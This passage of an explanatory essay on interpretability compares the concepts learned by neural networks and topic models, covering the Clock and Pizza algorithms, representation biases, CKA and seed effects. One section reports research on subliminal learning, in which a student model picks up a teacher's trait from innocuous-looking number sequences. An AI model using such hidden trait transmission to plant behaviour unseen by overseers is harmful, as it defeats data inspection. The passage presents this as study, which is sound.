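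A transformer with constant attention weights used the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point lies in the direction of 15 degrees from the centre. For 5 and 8, which also add up to 1 on the clock, it lies in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 30 degrees again. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the line through the centre at these two angles, so the network can find the answer from the pair of opposite "pizza slices" that contains the midpoint.

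The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. This weakness is visible in the scores that the two algorithms give to a possible answer $c$:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite positions on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in its scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

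Both networks arranged the numbers in circles, so a researcher who looked only at that arrangement might conclude that they had learned the same thing. The constant-attention network also had three circles that remained visible in its embeddings but hardly affected its answers. On their own, these reached only 16.7 per cent accuracy, while its three main circles reached 99.7 per cent.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two solutions are the same at a more abstract level. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the sets identify one number. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. Whether the networks share a solution therefore depends on how abstractly we describe it. Likewise, a sufficiently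 abstract description of a model's weather concept would fit any model that predicts hurricane articles well, but an intervention has to target something more specific.

### Equally important features with unequal strength

Networks may also share concepts but represent them with very different strengths. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to compute several features of their inputs. Even when a network had learned every feature, it represented some more strongly than others. A feature's strength depended on its complexity, when the network learned it, how common it was in the data and its position in the output.

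*Representation biases* (2025) explains that networks tend to learn simpler features first and to favour what they learn first. Pretraining a network on the harder feature narrowed the gap between it and the simpler one, but learning order didn't explain all of the gap. A harder feature can also be represented in several ways that no linear transformation converts into one another, whereas the natural representations of a linear feature are all linearly equivalent.

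These biases can make two networks with the same concepts look different. Suppose both networks record genre and weather, with variances of 9 and 1 in the first network and 1 and 9 in the second. Their CKA is 18/82, or about 0.22. K-means with two clusters would probably divide the articles by genre in the first network and by weather in the second. If LDA's weather topic matched a cluster in only the second network, it would be wrong to infer that the first had no concept of weather, or that weather mattered less to its output.

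### Subliminal learning

In the examples so far, researchers could recognise the patterns in the data. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to it. They call this subliminal learning. In the setup described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a prompt gives a teacher model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". A student model fine-tuned on these sequences sometimes acquires the obsession too, and may answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

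The effect occurred reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and it also occurred with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It appeared mainly when teacher and student shared a starting model, so if two students trained on the same sequences, perhaps only the one that shared the teacher's starting model would come to favour cats. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, so the fine-tuning method may also matter.

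A topic model of the sequences would probably show no theme of cats, though this is an inference from how LDA works, not an experimental result. LDA would treat each number as a word, so a topic could only be a list of numbers that tend to occur together. The teacher's preference for cats might affect which numbers these are, but a reader couldn't connect the list with cats. Subliminal learning is an unusual case, since the data came from another model and the student had already learned about cats. Still, it shows that the concepts a model acquires can depend on the weights it started from, which an analysis of the data alone would miss.

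### When one of the two models is a topic model

The training objective probably affects a network's concepts more than its architecture or seed does, but this is a judgement, because no study appears to have varied the three separately while comparing networks with a topic model. LDA only has to account for which words occur in each document, whereas predicting the next token depends heavily on grammar and the current sentence. A new objective can change a model's clusters even when the architecture and text stay the same, as happened when BERT was fine-tuned.

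Architecture matters almost as much as the objective, and the two are hard to separate because LDA's design follows from its account of how documents arise. Architecture makes a difference even among neural networks. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that the representations of recurrent networks grouped by architecture under both CKA and SVCCA. In the addition experiments, the Clock and Pizza networks differed mainly in their attention. LDA differs from a transformer much more than these networks differ from each other. For example, a transformer's hidden state can register more weather content without changing anything else, but LDA can't raise one topic's share without lowering others, because the shares add up to one. The two models also make different predictions, so the theorem about natural latents doesn't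 guarantee that their concepts agree.

The seed matters least for broad similarities, but it can determine whether a particular unit or topic exists. It is also the easiest of the three to vary, so it provides a useful baseline. A researcher could train two language models and fit two topic models on the same corpus, using a different seed each time. For every hurricane article, the researcher would find the ten nearest articles according to each model and measure how much these lists overlap between models. Averaging only over hurricane articles would keep agreement about music or football from raising the score. If the average overlap were 0.6 between the two language models, 0.5 between the two topic models and 0.15 between a language model and a topic model (these numbers are invented), the seed alone could hardly explain the low overlap between the two kinds of model.
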